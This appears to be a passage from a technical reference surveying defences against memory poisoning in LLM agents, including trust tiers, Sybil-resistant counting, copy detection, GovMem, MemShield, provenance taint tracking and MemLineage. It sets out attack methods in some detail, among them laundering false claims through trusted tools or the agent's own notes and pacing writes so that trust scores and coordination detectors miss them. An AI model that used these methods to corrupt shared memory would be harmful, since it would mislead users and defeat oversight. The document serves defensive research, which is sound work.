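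The same approach could apply to beliefs. A low-tier report of a migration would leave the agent's belief about PostgreSQL unchanged but prompt it to check the configuration file. A thousand false reports would then waste some checks without changing the belief, while one true report could lead to a correction. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues similarly suggest checking proposed redirects against an unalterable database before storing them. Checking works when a trusted record of the fact exists. An agent can easily read a configuration file, but it has nowhere to look up whether a client has changed their mind about a meeting.

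### Who assigns the tiers

In Singh's experiment, an oracle gave each channel its tier. A real system needs its own way to assign tiers, and most published designs use a fixed list. Aegis gives untrusted content a trust value of 0, unknown content 0.5, internal content 0.7, privileged content 0.85 and system content 1.0. The label depends only on the route the content arrived by, so no one has to know whether it is true.

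Those numbers are for a ranking score, and copying them into a Bayesian update would be a mistake. An r of 0.5 for unknown content is neutral when there are two candidate values, but when there are three, it lets 17 unknown statements overturn four trusted ones. An r of 1.0 is worse because it reduces the probability of every other value to zero, which no later evidence can reverse, so an error in one system message would become permanent. A tier in a belief update should estimate how often the channel is right, and it should always be less than 1.

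Louck is the most explicit about what a fixed list requires. A monitor outside the language model labels each write by its channel, never by its content. The channel has to prove its identity, for instance through encrypted connections that authenticate both ends, access tokens issued for one service, or signed responses from tools. All of Louck's guarantees depend on these labels being correct. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the monitor will label false statements as trusted, and requiring two independent parties limits the damage.

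Channel labels are also coarse. A web-search tool returns a database vendor's documentation and an anonymous forum post through the same channel, so both get the web's tier. A list of approved sites would separate them, but it would need more maintenance and give attackers more places to find an error.

The alternative is to learn trust from behavior. *SuperLocalMemory* gives each agent that writes to the shared memory a score and blocks agents that fall below 0.3 from writing or deleting. Consistent writes raise the score by 0.01, verified recalls by 0.015 and a low error rate by 0.02. Contradictory writes lower it by 0.02, sudden bursts by 0.025 and flagged content by 0.03. The system divides each change by 1 + 0.01n, where n is the number of signals already recorded for that agent, so each new signal changes the score less as the agent's history grows.

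Learned trust can respond when a once-reliable tool starts producing errors, which a fixed list can't do. In the paper's simulations, ten agents each performed 200 operations. The nine honest agents ended with an average trust score of 0.946, and the one that constantly poisoned memory ended with 0.048. The system's developer designed these simulations, which used a slightly different update formula from the published one and a starting score of 0.667 instead of 1.0.

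In the harder test, an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content for another 100. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough for a block, but the paper doesn't report how many false writes the memory accepted first. If every false write in the simulation counted equally, the score would have crossed the 0.3 threshold for a block after about 77. The published update gives a similar answer for an agent that starts at 1.0 and incurs only the penalty for contradiction. That agent would be blocked after about 42 false writes if it were new, 84 if it had 100 good signals behind it, and 460 if it had 1,000. These estimates are this reference's own arithmetic. Overturning four trusted observations takes only five from an equally trusted agent, so the block comes far too late to protect a single belief. It is more useful for limiting how many different beliefs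 one agent can corrupt.

A patient attacker might avoid the block. Two consistent writes raise an agent's score almost exactly as much as one contradictory write lowers it, so an agent that mixes them in that ratio keeps its score nearly level. The penalty for bursts encourages the attacker to work slowly, but a slow attacker can still change a fact that nobody restates.

The penalty for contradiction also falls on honest agents. The first agent to report that a project has moved to MongoDB loses trust because its report contradicts the existing memories. An attacker who states falsehoods about subjects not covered in memory contradicts nothing and may even gain trust. The trust score can distinguish the honest agent from the attacker only after someone has established which statements were true. The score also applies to the agent that wrote the memory, even when that agent was honestly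 repeating a false web page.

A memory can combine learned and fixed trust by again taking the minimum, this time of the channel's tier, the wording score and the writer's record. A bad record would then lower an agent's influence, but even a long good record could never raise it above its channel's tier. An attacker who behaves well at first would therefore gain nothing on a low-tier channel, though on a high-tier channel the good behavior would still delay the attacker's loss of trust.

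## Many sources or one: fake, copied and independent support

A cap on each source's total influence limits the effect of repetition, but one person with many accounts can get around it if the memory counts each account as a separate source.

Provenance doesn't determine what counts as one source. A record may correctly show that five statements came from five accounts on five websites, even though one person owns them all. Five honest writers can also provide less support than they seem to, if four copied the fifth. Both cases violate the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires, but fake accounts are harder to deal with because their owner tries to hide the connection.

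### One party behind many names

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term for peer-to-peer networks, where computers store files or run calculations for each other. These networks often give the same file to several machines in case one is faulty or hostile. The extra copies add no protection if one attacker controls all of those machines' identities.

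A network can ask a trusted agency to certify that two identities belong to different parties, test the identities itself, or let accepted identities vouch for new ones. A test must use a task that one party can't do twice at once, such as solving a separate computational puzzle for each identity. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. The network must also test all identities at the same time, or an attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same computer and collect an identity for each.

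Vouching has a similar weakness. If any three accepted identities can admit a new one, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit any number of others. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how evenly resources are spread and how closely the honest parties coordinate.

An agent has even fewer defenses than a peer-to-peer network, because it can't send a puzzle to whoever wrote a web page or last month's email. That leaves certification, which *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes as the only approach that could eliminate these attacks completely. According to the survey, ensuring that each party has only one identity takes a manual or in-person process in practice, and the certifying authority must also find and revoke stolen identities. A company can do this for its employees'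 accounts, but nobody does it for people who write web pages.

Some systems limit fake identities by relying on an authority that exists for another purpose. CFS, a cooperative storage system, derives each machine's identity partly from its IP address, so posing as more machines takes more addresses. This works only while addresses are hard to get, and Douceur warned that a proposed privacy feature of IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, would undo much of the central allocation that CFS assumed. A memory that treats each web domain as one source depends on domain registration in the same way. Five domains cost very little, so a cap per domain mainly stops attackers who post everything on one domain.

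*Attacking Bitcoin* (2022) describes the eclipse attack, in which a Bitcoin node receives blocks of transactions only from the attacker. The node can't see what the rest of the network is doing and may accept an alternative branch of the transaction history, but it still rejects every invalid transaction and block, which limits the harm. A flood of false observations that fills every place in an agent's retrieval results isolates the agent in much the same way. But the agent has no comparable test of validity, because a false observation such as "the database is MongoDB" is as well-formed as a true one.

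### Copies of one original

False reports can also spread through honest sources. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. An agent that read such a report on five websites would hold observations from five publishers, but all five observations might come from one mistake.

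Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed the classic method for detecting copying from the data alone. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is right about everyone, and two of the others copied from a third. A majority vote gets three employers wrong because the copied errors outnumber the correct values.

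The method relies on the fact that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Two accurate sources will often agree without any copying, but two independent sources will seldom make the same mistake. Let ε be the chance that an independent statement is false, n the number of possible false values and c the chance that a copier copied a given value. Then the probability that two sources share a false value is

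ε²/n if they are independent, and cε + (1 − c)ε²/n if one copies the other.

With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, the probabilities are 0.4 and about 16 percent, so one shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. A shared true value multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by 5. (We chose n and worked out these figures for this reference.)

Dong and colleagues then reduce the votes of likely copiers. They count the sources for a value one at a time and weight each vote by the probability that it is independent of those already counted. If three sources agree and each pair has a 40 percent chance of being dependent, their votes are worth 1, 0.68 and 0.46. If copying is certain, the votes are worth 1, 0.2, 0.04 and so on, and a thousand copies add up to no more than 1.25 votes (this reference's own arithmetic). This is close to capping the total votes from one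 source, except that the method infers from the data which sources belong together.

Detecting copiers and identifying false values each depend on the other, so the method alternates between them until the answers stop changing. In the example, it first gives an 87 percent chance that the two honest sources are dependent, because they agree on three researchers. The figure falls to 18 percent once the method classifies those shared values as true. It gets four of the five employers right, and all five when it also weights each source by its estimated accuracy. A source of accuracy A gets the weight ln[nA/(1 − A)], the same weight that Singh's Bayesian update gives an observation of reliability A.

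The method needs sources that have made statements about many things, but a flood can come from new accounts that each state a single fact. Suppose fifty such accounts name MongoDB and four honest sources name PostgreSQL, with the same settings as before and a 20 percent starting chance that any two sources are dependent. If the memory assumes PostgreSQL is correct, the fifty accounts share a false value and look like copies, so they lose by about 1.4 votes to 3.0. If it assumes MongoDB is correct, the four honest sources look like copies and lose by about 1.4 votes to 5.4. The method therefore confirms whichever answer the memory assumes, and if the first vote counts all sources equally, that answer is MongoDB. (These figures are this report's own calculations for the basic version of the method.) The memory would need some trusted observations to start from, which again means relying on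 provenance.

The method also assumes that facts don't change. After a real migration, honest sources that haven't been updated will all give the same outdated value and may look as if they copied each other.

### When agents repeat each other

A system that runs several agents can record which prompt, tool and document each agent used, so it doesn't have to infer copying from shared mistakes. GovMem, described in *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026), uses such records to decide whether a lesson that several agents seem to have learned should go into long-term memory. *The Price of Safety* (2026) classifies memory defenses by whether they act when an agent stores, retrieves or uses a memory, and GovMem acts at storage.

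GovMem first collects similar observations into one candidate memory. It groups the observations that share a prompt, a tool, earlier context or a parent event, so they don't count as independent votes. Then it looks for counterevidence and checks whether the claim holds in the setting where agents would reuse it, such as a particular software version. Finally, it promotes the candidate to long-term memory, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

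Qi and colleagues measure false promotion, the share of promoted memories that should not have been promoted. On their synthetic benchmark, it was 59.7 percent when the system counted observations and 62.5 percent when it counted unique sources. By this reference's own calculation, counting sources did worse because it dropped half the valid memories that counting observations had promoted, but only about 44 percent of the invalid ones. A true claim may well have spread from one source, and a false one may reach several agents through a shared prompt. A score resembling confidence did worst, at 72.9 percent. GovMem with its verification step reduced false promotion to 4.0 percent, promoted 96 percent of the valid memories and sent 15.1 percent of candidates to review. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark suits the signals their method uses.

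They also labeled 120 candidate memories from 79 recorded agent runs and reports in their own project. The results, in percent, were:

| Rule | False promotion | Valid memories promoted | Candidates sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of observations | 44.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Unique sources | 40.0 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| Unique sources plus a check of scope | 37.1 | 98.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7 | 97.0 | 37.5 |
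| Review of all correlated evidence | 3.3 | 88.1 | 49.2 |
| Dependency-aware promotion (GovMem) | 3.2 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

GovMem's low rate of false promotion comes mostly from handing decisions to people. It promoted 31 candidates, one of them wrongly. A much simpler rule, which sends every candidate with correlated evidence to review, made about two mistakes in 61 promotions (calculated for this reference). The simpler rule was about as safe, promoted nearly twice as many valid memories and needed less review, and Qi and colleagues say that GovMem does not beat it. On the 35 candidates they held out from development, GovMem's false-promotion rate was 11.1 percent, with an interval from 0 to 37.5 percent.

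The labels do support the idea behind both rules. In a subset of 83 candidates, 46 had independent evidence, and only 7 of those were unsafe to promote. The other 37 had evidence that was copied, correlated, untrusted or of unknown origin, and 31 of them were unsafe. We calculated these counts from the published rates. Knowing whether evidence is independent is therefore useful, even if GovMem's more elaborate treatment of dependent evidence adds little so far.

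Runs of two public coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, were a harder test. Qi and colleagues picked 133 candidates for close review, including 72 that the dependency-aware rule had promoted and 11 that had passed a stricter verification check. Two reviewers labeled the candidates and settled their disagreements. They rejected 114, marked 19 as needing further review, and considered none safe to promote automatically. The supposed verification was often standard output from a testing tool, a list of files or the agent's own account of its debugging. The result shows that a system can track dependence carefully and still count irrelevant text as evidence. It doesn't show that agents never produce memories worth keeping, since the researchers selected these candidates partly because they looked suspicious.

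Most of these candidates are lessons from ordinary work, so the figures don't measure resistance to an attacker. Someone flooding the memory could also try to overload the reviewers. Grouping similar observations should reduce fifty versions of one false claim to a single item to review, but it wouldn't reduce the number of items if all fifty claims were different.

### Signs of coordination

Even if an attacker uses several accounts, the accounts may give themselves away by writing at the same time. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look for this at retrieval. Their defense examines the four memories fetched for a question and calculates three numbers without reading the text:

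- the share of pairs written within a short time of each other
- the amount of overlap among the writers, which is 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of memories
- the largest share of memories with the same context tag, such as a session identifier

In one example, the user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. The answer is yes in three of the four memories, and one account wrote all three within four seconds in a single session. A formula combines three numbers, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, into a score of 0.91. This is above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the whole set. If the score is below the threshold, a language model judges each memory separately.

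In the researchers' own tests, which covered four models, three retrieval methods and four datasets, MemShield detected 99 percent of the poisoned sets on average. The language-model judge alone detected 38 percent. With Mistral-7B, the judge detected none, because the model rated nearly everything as malicious, which pushed the calibrated threshold too high for any set to exceed. Using only the three metadata numbers, MemShield still detected 99 percent, so almost all of the protection came from the metadata.

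MemShield wrongly flagged 9.6 percent of clean sets on average. Deshmukh and Das say in their abstract that the system stays within a bound of about 8.2 percent, but their theorem covers only the judge. The metadata check has its own threshold, set to flag about 5 percent of clean sets, so false alarms from the two together could reach roughly 13 percent (this reference's own arithmetic). The rate may be higher in some ordinary uses, such as when a user spends an afternoon describing a new project to an assistant, because the resulting memories have one writer, come from a single session and are close together in time.

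The researchers also tested attackers who try to avoid detection. Detection fell to 87 percent when the attacker spread the writes over time, 73 percent when the attacker changed accounts and 47 percent when the attacker evaded all three signals at once. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that evading all three turns the attack into a single-entry attack, which they don't claim to stop. But the memories still support each other because they state the same thing. If four accounts write the same false value on different days and in different sessions, one attacker still gets four votes. MemShield therefore slows a flood and forces the attacker to use more accounts, which may be enough against a careless attacker.

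### Confirmation by independent trusted parties

TMA-NM, Louck's design for acting on outside information, doesn't count unknown sources as support. Only the user or k independent trusted parties (two by default) can clear an untrusted value for a consequential action. A thousand fake accounts add nothing toward k, because the system labels them all as untrusted and keeps that label even if the agent rewrites what they said.

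This is one way to supply the central authority that Douceur's result requires. The system's monitor authenticates each trusted party and keeps the list of them. Louck treats two parties as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and get their data from different places, so two services from one vendor would not count as independent.

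To test the rule, Louck let an attacker take over trusted parties and have them confirm the false value. The attack success rates with three language models, in percent, were:

| Parties the attacker controls | Confirmations required (k) | Simple count of parties | Count that checks domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent | 2 | 67 | 67 |
| Two in the same domain | 2 | 67 | 0 |
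| Two independent | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With two compromised parties in one domain, the simple count fails, but the domain check stops every attack. Neither method helps when the attacker controls two independent parties, which is unavoidable with a threshold of two. The attack success rate in that case is 67 percent instead of 100, probably because the agents didn't always attempt the attacker's action. Louck built both the defense and the test, and the zero success rates follow directly from the rule, so the table mainly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly.

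A longer list of trusted parties makes it easier for an honest user to find two confirmations, but it also gives an attacker more pairs to try. Suppose the attacker has a 1 percent chance of compromising any given party, independently of the others. With three parties that can all confirm the value, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.03 percent. With ten, it is about 0.43 percent (this reference's own arithmetic).

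Parties can share a weakness that the monitor doesn't know about. A registry and a payment service run by different companies might both load their account numbers from the same supplier's file, so one false entry would produce two confirmations. Louck names such correlated failure as the remaining risk and suggests mapping the parties' dependencies. The method of Dong and colleagues could help, because trusted parties make statements about many things over a long period. If the registry and the payment service keep making the same rare mistakes, they probably share a source, even if it doesn't appear in their contracts.

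In Louck's tests, attacks still never succeeded without the confirmation and approval path, but average utility across eight models fell from 96 to 77 percent because legitimate actions that depended on outside information were lost. A higher k also makes more work for the user, because an action with two confirmations goes ahead automatically when k is two but needs the user's approval when k is three. Louck therefore recommends a k of two for routine actions that can be undone, a higher k for large payments or changes to permissions, and the user's direct approval for the most sensitive actions.

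We don't know how often routine actions have even two independent confirmations, and Louck leaves measuring this to future work. When an action lacks them, the agent has to ask its user, and a user who gets many of these requests may start approving them without checking.

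## False statements that arrive through trusted tools and the agent's own notes

An attacker can exploit a trusted source without taking it over. Suppose a company's agent reads support tickets through an authenticated tool, and anyone can open a ticket. The attacker opens one and falsely claims in it that the project's database is MongoDB. The tool returns the text accurately, and the memory stores it as an observation from a trusted tool.

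The agent's own notes can have the same effect. The agent reads a web page containing the false claim, writes a note that the project uses MongoDB, and weeks later retrieves the note as its own work. Both are cases of laundering, in which an untrusted statement passes through a trusted tool or the agent's own notes and loses its origin. The records in memory are genuine, because the tool did return the ticket and the agent did write the note, but they show only the last step the statement passed through.

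### Why a cap then uses the wrong tier

Under Singh's cap, a confidently worded ticket from a tool with a tier of 0.9 gets a reliability r of 0.9, even though a stranger wrote it. Five such tickets are enough to overturn four trusted observations of the same reliability (this reference's own arithmetic).

A cap on each source's total influence limits the damage if the memory counts the whole tool as one source. But the cap also limits the influence of true statements from the tool, and the attacker can send the same false claim through the shared calendar, the company wiki and the agent's notes as well.

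Singh tested laundering by sending the false observations through a trusted tool. Attack success rose from 0 to 100 percent when the observations inherited the tool's tier, and fell back to 0 when they kept the tier of their untrusted origin. A false report of a migration produced the same two results in the small coding assistant. Singh says the defense requires the origin label to stay with the observation, but doesn't implement this for real systems, so the test setup presumably supplied the label. The return to 0 therefore confirms only that the cap works once it has the right tier.

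### How often summaries lose the source

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often models drop the source of information when they write it to memory. They gave models outside content, such as web pages and messages, and had them condense it into notes for a later task. They counted a note as laundered if it presented the outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. Across six open models and several sets of attack cases, 86.7 to 100 percent of the notes were laundered.

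These rates probably overstate the problem for current products. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and dated from 2023 and 2024. Their prompt asked for helpful memories but didn't tell them to track sources. Laundering didn't always lead to harm. In 96 cases adapted from AgentDojo, a public test suite for attacks on agents, Qwen2.5-3B laundered 99 percent of the claims, but only 8.3 percent of the attacks succeeded.

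Asking the model to mention sources in its notes didn't solve the problem. On a synthetic set with the same model, attacks succeeded 86.7 percent of the time with ordinary notes and 96.7 percent with notes that included readable source information. Searching the ordinary notes for signs of an outside origin left the rate at 86.7 percent, because the summary had already removed those signs. The system therefore has to record the origin separately from the text, before the model rewrites the text.

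### Carrying the untrusted label along

Taint tracking does this by passing the untrusted label of an input to everything derived from it. Louck and Xu and colleagues describe similar procedures:

1. When an observation arrives, a monitor labels it according to its authenticated channel.
2. When a model or tool produces something new, the monitor gives the result the least trusted label among its inputs.
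3. The label rises only if the user or enough independent trusted parties explicitly endorse the claim.

A note based on a web page therefore remains untrusted, as does a summary of that note written a month later. For notes with several sources, Xu and colleagues apply the rule to each claim separately:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it.

Their levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Suppose a note combines the project's name, which the user gave, with the database, which came from a web page. The name keeps the user's level and the database gets the external level. Only an endorsement recorded by the platform can raise a level, and each endorsement applies to one user, one target and one kind of action.

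In a Bayesian memory, the cap could use the same rule:

r = min(channel tier, tiers of all original sources, wording score).

For a confident ticket from a stranger, this gives min(0.9, 0.2, 0.96), or 0.2. (The formula is this reference's own extension of Singh's cap.) The memory should also carry over each source's identity. If the agent summarizes one web page in four sessions and labels the notes only as "untrusted", a total cap would count them as four sources instead of one.

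Tools are harder to handle because the monitor usually can't see inside them. Louck labels a tool's output according to the arguments and memories the agent passes to it. If the agent sends a claim from a web page to a formatting tool, the formatted text stays untrusted. But this doesn't cover the support ticket, because the false statement was already in the tool's database. The agent asks for the ticket by number, and if the user supplied the number, every input is trusted, so the ticket's text is labeled trusted too.

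Louck handles this with a list of tools that are authoritative for what they return. The monitor trusts an output only if the tool is on the list and all its inputs are trusted. Whoever maintains the list must therefore know that strangers can write to the ticket system, and must leave it off. That decision is easy for a ticket system but harder for a customer database in which employees fill in some fields and customers fill in others. Xu and colleagues suggest that tools attach signed descriptions of their inputs and outputs. These could support a separate label for each field, but only for tools whose developers provide the descriptions.

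### When a derivation link disappears

A memory could instead store links from each note to the material behind it and follow them when the agent is about to act. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) combines such links with digital signatures. A signature shows who wrote an entry but not what the writer relied on, so the agent's signature on a laundered note is still valid.

MemLineage gives each entry a trust level from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust. Each link from a parent entry to a derived one has a weight between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much the parent influenced the result. A derived entry takes the highest number among the parents whose link weight exceeds a threshold, τ:

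level(entry) = max{level(parent) : weight of link > τ}.

Summaries that descend from an external page stay untrusted if every link from the page is above the threshold. But the rule fully trusts an entry with no link above the threshold, so a summary could lose the untrusted label if it changes the page's wording enough or if an attacker tricks the model that scores the links. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this risk. They harden the scoring model against instructions in the text it reads, and note that a developer can make "untrusted" the default, though this causes more false alarms.

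The risk grows as the agent summarizes its own summaries. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later link had 70 percent of the previous weight, so the fifth had a weight of about 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the first four links and drop the fifth, so the fifth summary would become trusted (this reference's own arithmetic). Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of that length. They chose the weights for the test, so the test doesn't show how quickly links weaken in real use.

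MemLineage can also skip scoring and give a weight of 1 to everything in the model's context when it wrote the note. Ouyang and Hou used this setting for their main results. In scripted tests of three kinds of memory attack, MemLineage stopped all three, while signatures alone stopped only the one in which the attacker had no valid signature.

Another test used live models to study laundering, in which the agent summarizes an outside document in one session and retrieves only the summary in the next. Without a defense, GPT-5.3 Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model did so. A third model never attempted the action, even without a defense. With so few trials, the true rate for GPT-5.3 Codex under MemLineage could be as high as 16 percent.

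### Louck's comparison of defenses

Louck compared five types of defense, including TMA-NM, which labels memories by origin and follows the three steps above. The test covered eight models, among them GPT-5 Chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older than the frontier models of late 2026. A direct attack stored the false content openly, and a laundered one used the agent's summary, a trusted tool or made-up corroboration. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's action. The success rates, in percent, were:

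| Defense | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Content trust | 0 | 68 |
| Lineage (derivation links) | 0 | 47 |
| Tracking within one session | 84 | 68 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 |

Content trust stopped every direct attack but did no better than no defense once the attacker had laundered the content. Tracking within one session failed because Louck assumed that this kind of defense treats everything already in memory as clean. A separate experiment by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) suggests that the assumption is fair. FIDES, a system of this kind, lost its integrity label between sessions in 101 of 110 cases, while labels stored in the memory's own metadata blocked 107 of the 110 attacks.

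TMA-NM had no failures in 192 attempts at each type of attack. Its rule doesn't depend on the model, so testing newer models would mainly show how often they attempt the attacker's action without a defense. Louck designed both TMA-NM and the benchmark, and the rule necessarily produces zero failures if the labels are correct.

The lineage row measures Louck's reconstruction of MemLineage, which blocks an action only if a link to an untrusted ancestor survives. The test assumes that laundering through a summary or a tool breaks the link, so the 47 percent shows what can happen after a link disappears, not how often MemLineage loses one. With the setting that links everything in the context, a summary would keep its link to the web page. The support ticket might still get through, because it enters through the tool's database and may not leave a link to any untrusted entry.

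In a smaller test with three models, Louck changed the reconstruction so that it refused to act when the links were inconclusive. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78 to 0 percent, but the rate for attacks through trusted tools stayed at 74 percent. The stricter rule also blocked every legitimate action with inconclusive links, all of which the original had allowed.

Louck also ran TMA-NM with Mem0, which rewrites statements when it stores them. The monitor kept the labels in its own record, where Mem0 couldn't change them. Attacks succeeded 50 percent of the time without the defense and in none of 96 trials with it, and both versions allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. This suggests designers can add origin labels to an existing memory product without rebuilding it.

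### What the theorems establish

Louck supports the design with three theorems about a simplified memory:

1. If a defense decides whether to act from a memory's content, or from a link that rewording can change, an attacker can launder a memory past it.
2. Without a label fixed to the origin at write time, some sequence of steps leads to an unauthorized action.
3. If the label is fixed to the origin and only independent trusted parties or the user's approval can override it, no sequence of steps leads to an unauthorized action.

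A program checked these claims in every possible state of a model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two trusted parties. For the third theorem, it checked 3,270 states. Louck also argues that the third theorem extends to larger memories. The program checked part of that argument and the rest was done by hand, so no full machine-checked proof yet covers memories of every size.

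The first theorem assumes that a paraphrase can change both a memory's text and its links. This assumption fits a system in which another language model judges the links from the text, but not one that automatically records everything in the context. Louck accepts that a lineage system with labels fixed to origin would be safe, but regards it as a version of TMA-NM. The disagreement with MemLineage is therefore mainly about what records the links and whether an attacker can influence that record.

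All three theorems assume that the channel labels are correct, and like the design itself, they cover only consequential actions. Louck reports that memories still biased answers under every defense tested, including TMA-NM. So if an agent's memory must hold correct beliefs, the agent needs to use the labels when it updates the memory as well as when it approves actions.

### Too many untrusted notes

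The safest version of taint tracking labels a note untrusted if anything untrusted was in the context when the agent wrote it. But agents read a lot of outside material, and most of it is harmless. Suppose 5 percent of a memory's records are untrusted and the agent draws ten at random before writing a note. The chance that at least one is untrusted is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If the untrusted share rises to 20 percent, the chance is 89 percent (this reference's own arithmetic). New untrusted notes go back into the memory and raise the share, so the agent might eventually produce few trusted notes.

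An attacker could speed this up with a flood of irrelevant pages. Honest notes written alongside those pages would become untrusted and lose their influence, even though the pages wouldn't directly change the belief about PostgreSQL. Labeling each claim separately reduces this problem if the system can tell which sources support which claim. When Xu and colleagues' system can't tell, it uses the lowest level among all the possible sources.

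How much the agent loses also depends on what the label does. MemLineage still lets the agent retrieve untrusted notes and blocks them only from justifying sensitive actions. An update rule that ignores untrusted observations loses more, because it discards true corrections along with false claims.

Missing labels cause similar losses. Xu and colleagues' defense requires a recorded user confirmation for purchases, emails, deletions and other risky actions. Removing 20 percent of the source labels let no attacks succeed, but it cut the share of confirmed actions that went through from 100 to 81.4 percent. Wrong labels are more dangerous. Forging 10 percent of the confirmation labels let 8.8 percent of attacks succeed, and mislabeling 10 percent of the risky actions as harmless let 11.2 percent succeed.

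Retrieval can also miss a valid confirmation. When the store held twenty irrelevant memories and the search returned up to ten results, Xu and colleagues' system completed 79.4 percent of confirmed actions, because the search sometimes missed the record of the confirmation. When the search returned up to twenty, the system completed 99 percent. A flood could push confirmations out of the results, which could stop legitimate actions but wouldn't get a false one approved.

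### Asking the user, or finding a trusted value

When a label blocks an action, the agent can ask the user. In 50 of Xu and colleagues' test cases, the memory lacked the support the action needed, and one confirmation was enough in all 50. They didn't study whether people keep reading such requests after weeks of approving them.

If an untrusted note supplied the account number for a payment and a trusted bill contains the right one, MemLineage can replace the number and continue. Ouyang and Hou tested this on six banking tasks. The agent completed five with replacement and four when the system only refused the untrusted value. It also completed four when the system removed the untrusted text and let the model try again, but the model kept proposing the same action. The system therefore refused an average of 5.17 calls per task, compared with 0.33 with replacement.

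Six tasks are too few to show that replacement is more useful than refusal, although the difference in refused calls is large. Ouyang and Hou also took the trusted values from the benchmark's answers, as a stand-in for authenticated records such as a bank's invoices. In practice, someone has to connect those records, and replacement works only when one of them contains the value the agent needs.

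### Which stored value did the model use?

To block an action based on an untrusted value, the system has to trace the value to the memory it came from. This is fairly easy for a bank account number, because the system can compare the number in the payment request with the numbers in memory. It is harder for a choice of database. The agent may read a laundered note that the project uses MongoDB and then write a query in MongoDB's syntax without naming MongoDB, so searching the query for words from the note would find nothing.

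Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade text matching and that a model could assemble a harmful value from harmless-looking fragments. The main benchmark avoided the problem because the monitor already had each memory's origin. Louck suggests attaching an unforgeable token to each value and passing the token along whenever the agent uses the value, but leaves this to future work. Even with tokens, fragments would be a problem if the model combined them in its own reasoning, where the monitor can't observe which ones the model used.

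Logs help only if they include memory retrieval. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, points out that some frameworks insert memories into the model's context without a tool call, so a log of tool calls doesn't show what the model read. Recording each retrieval separately shows which memories the model received, but not which one it relied on.

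A Bayesian memory avoids part of the problem because it computes its belief from labeled observations before the agent queries it. No one has to work out which of five notes the model relied on when it chose between PostgreSQL and MongoDB. But each observation still needs a source label. When the agent writes an observation after reading ten documents, labeling it means either working out which documents the agent used or treating the observation as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy of the ten.
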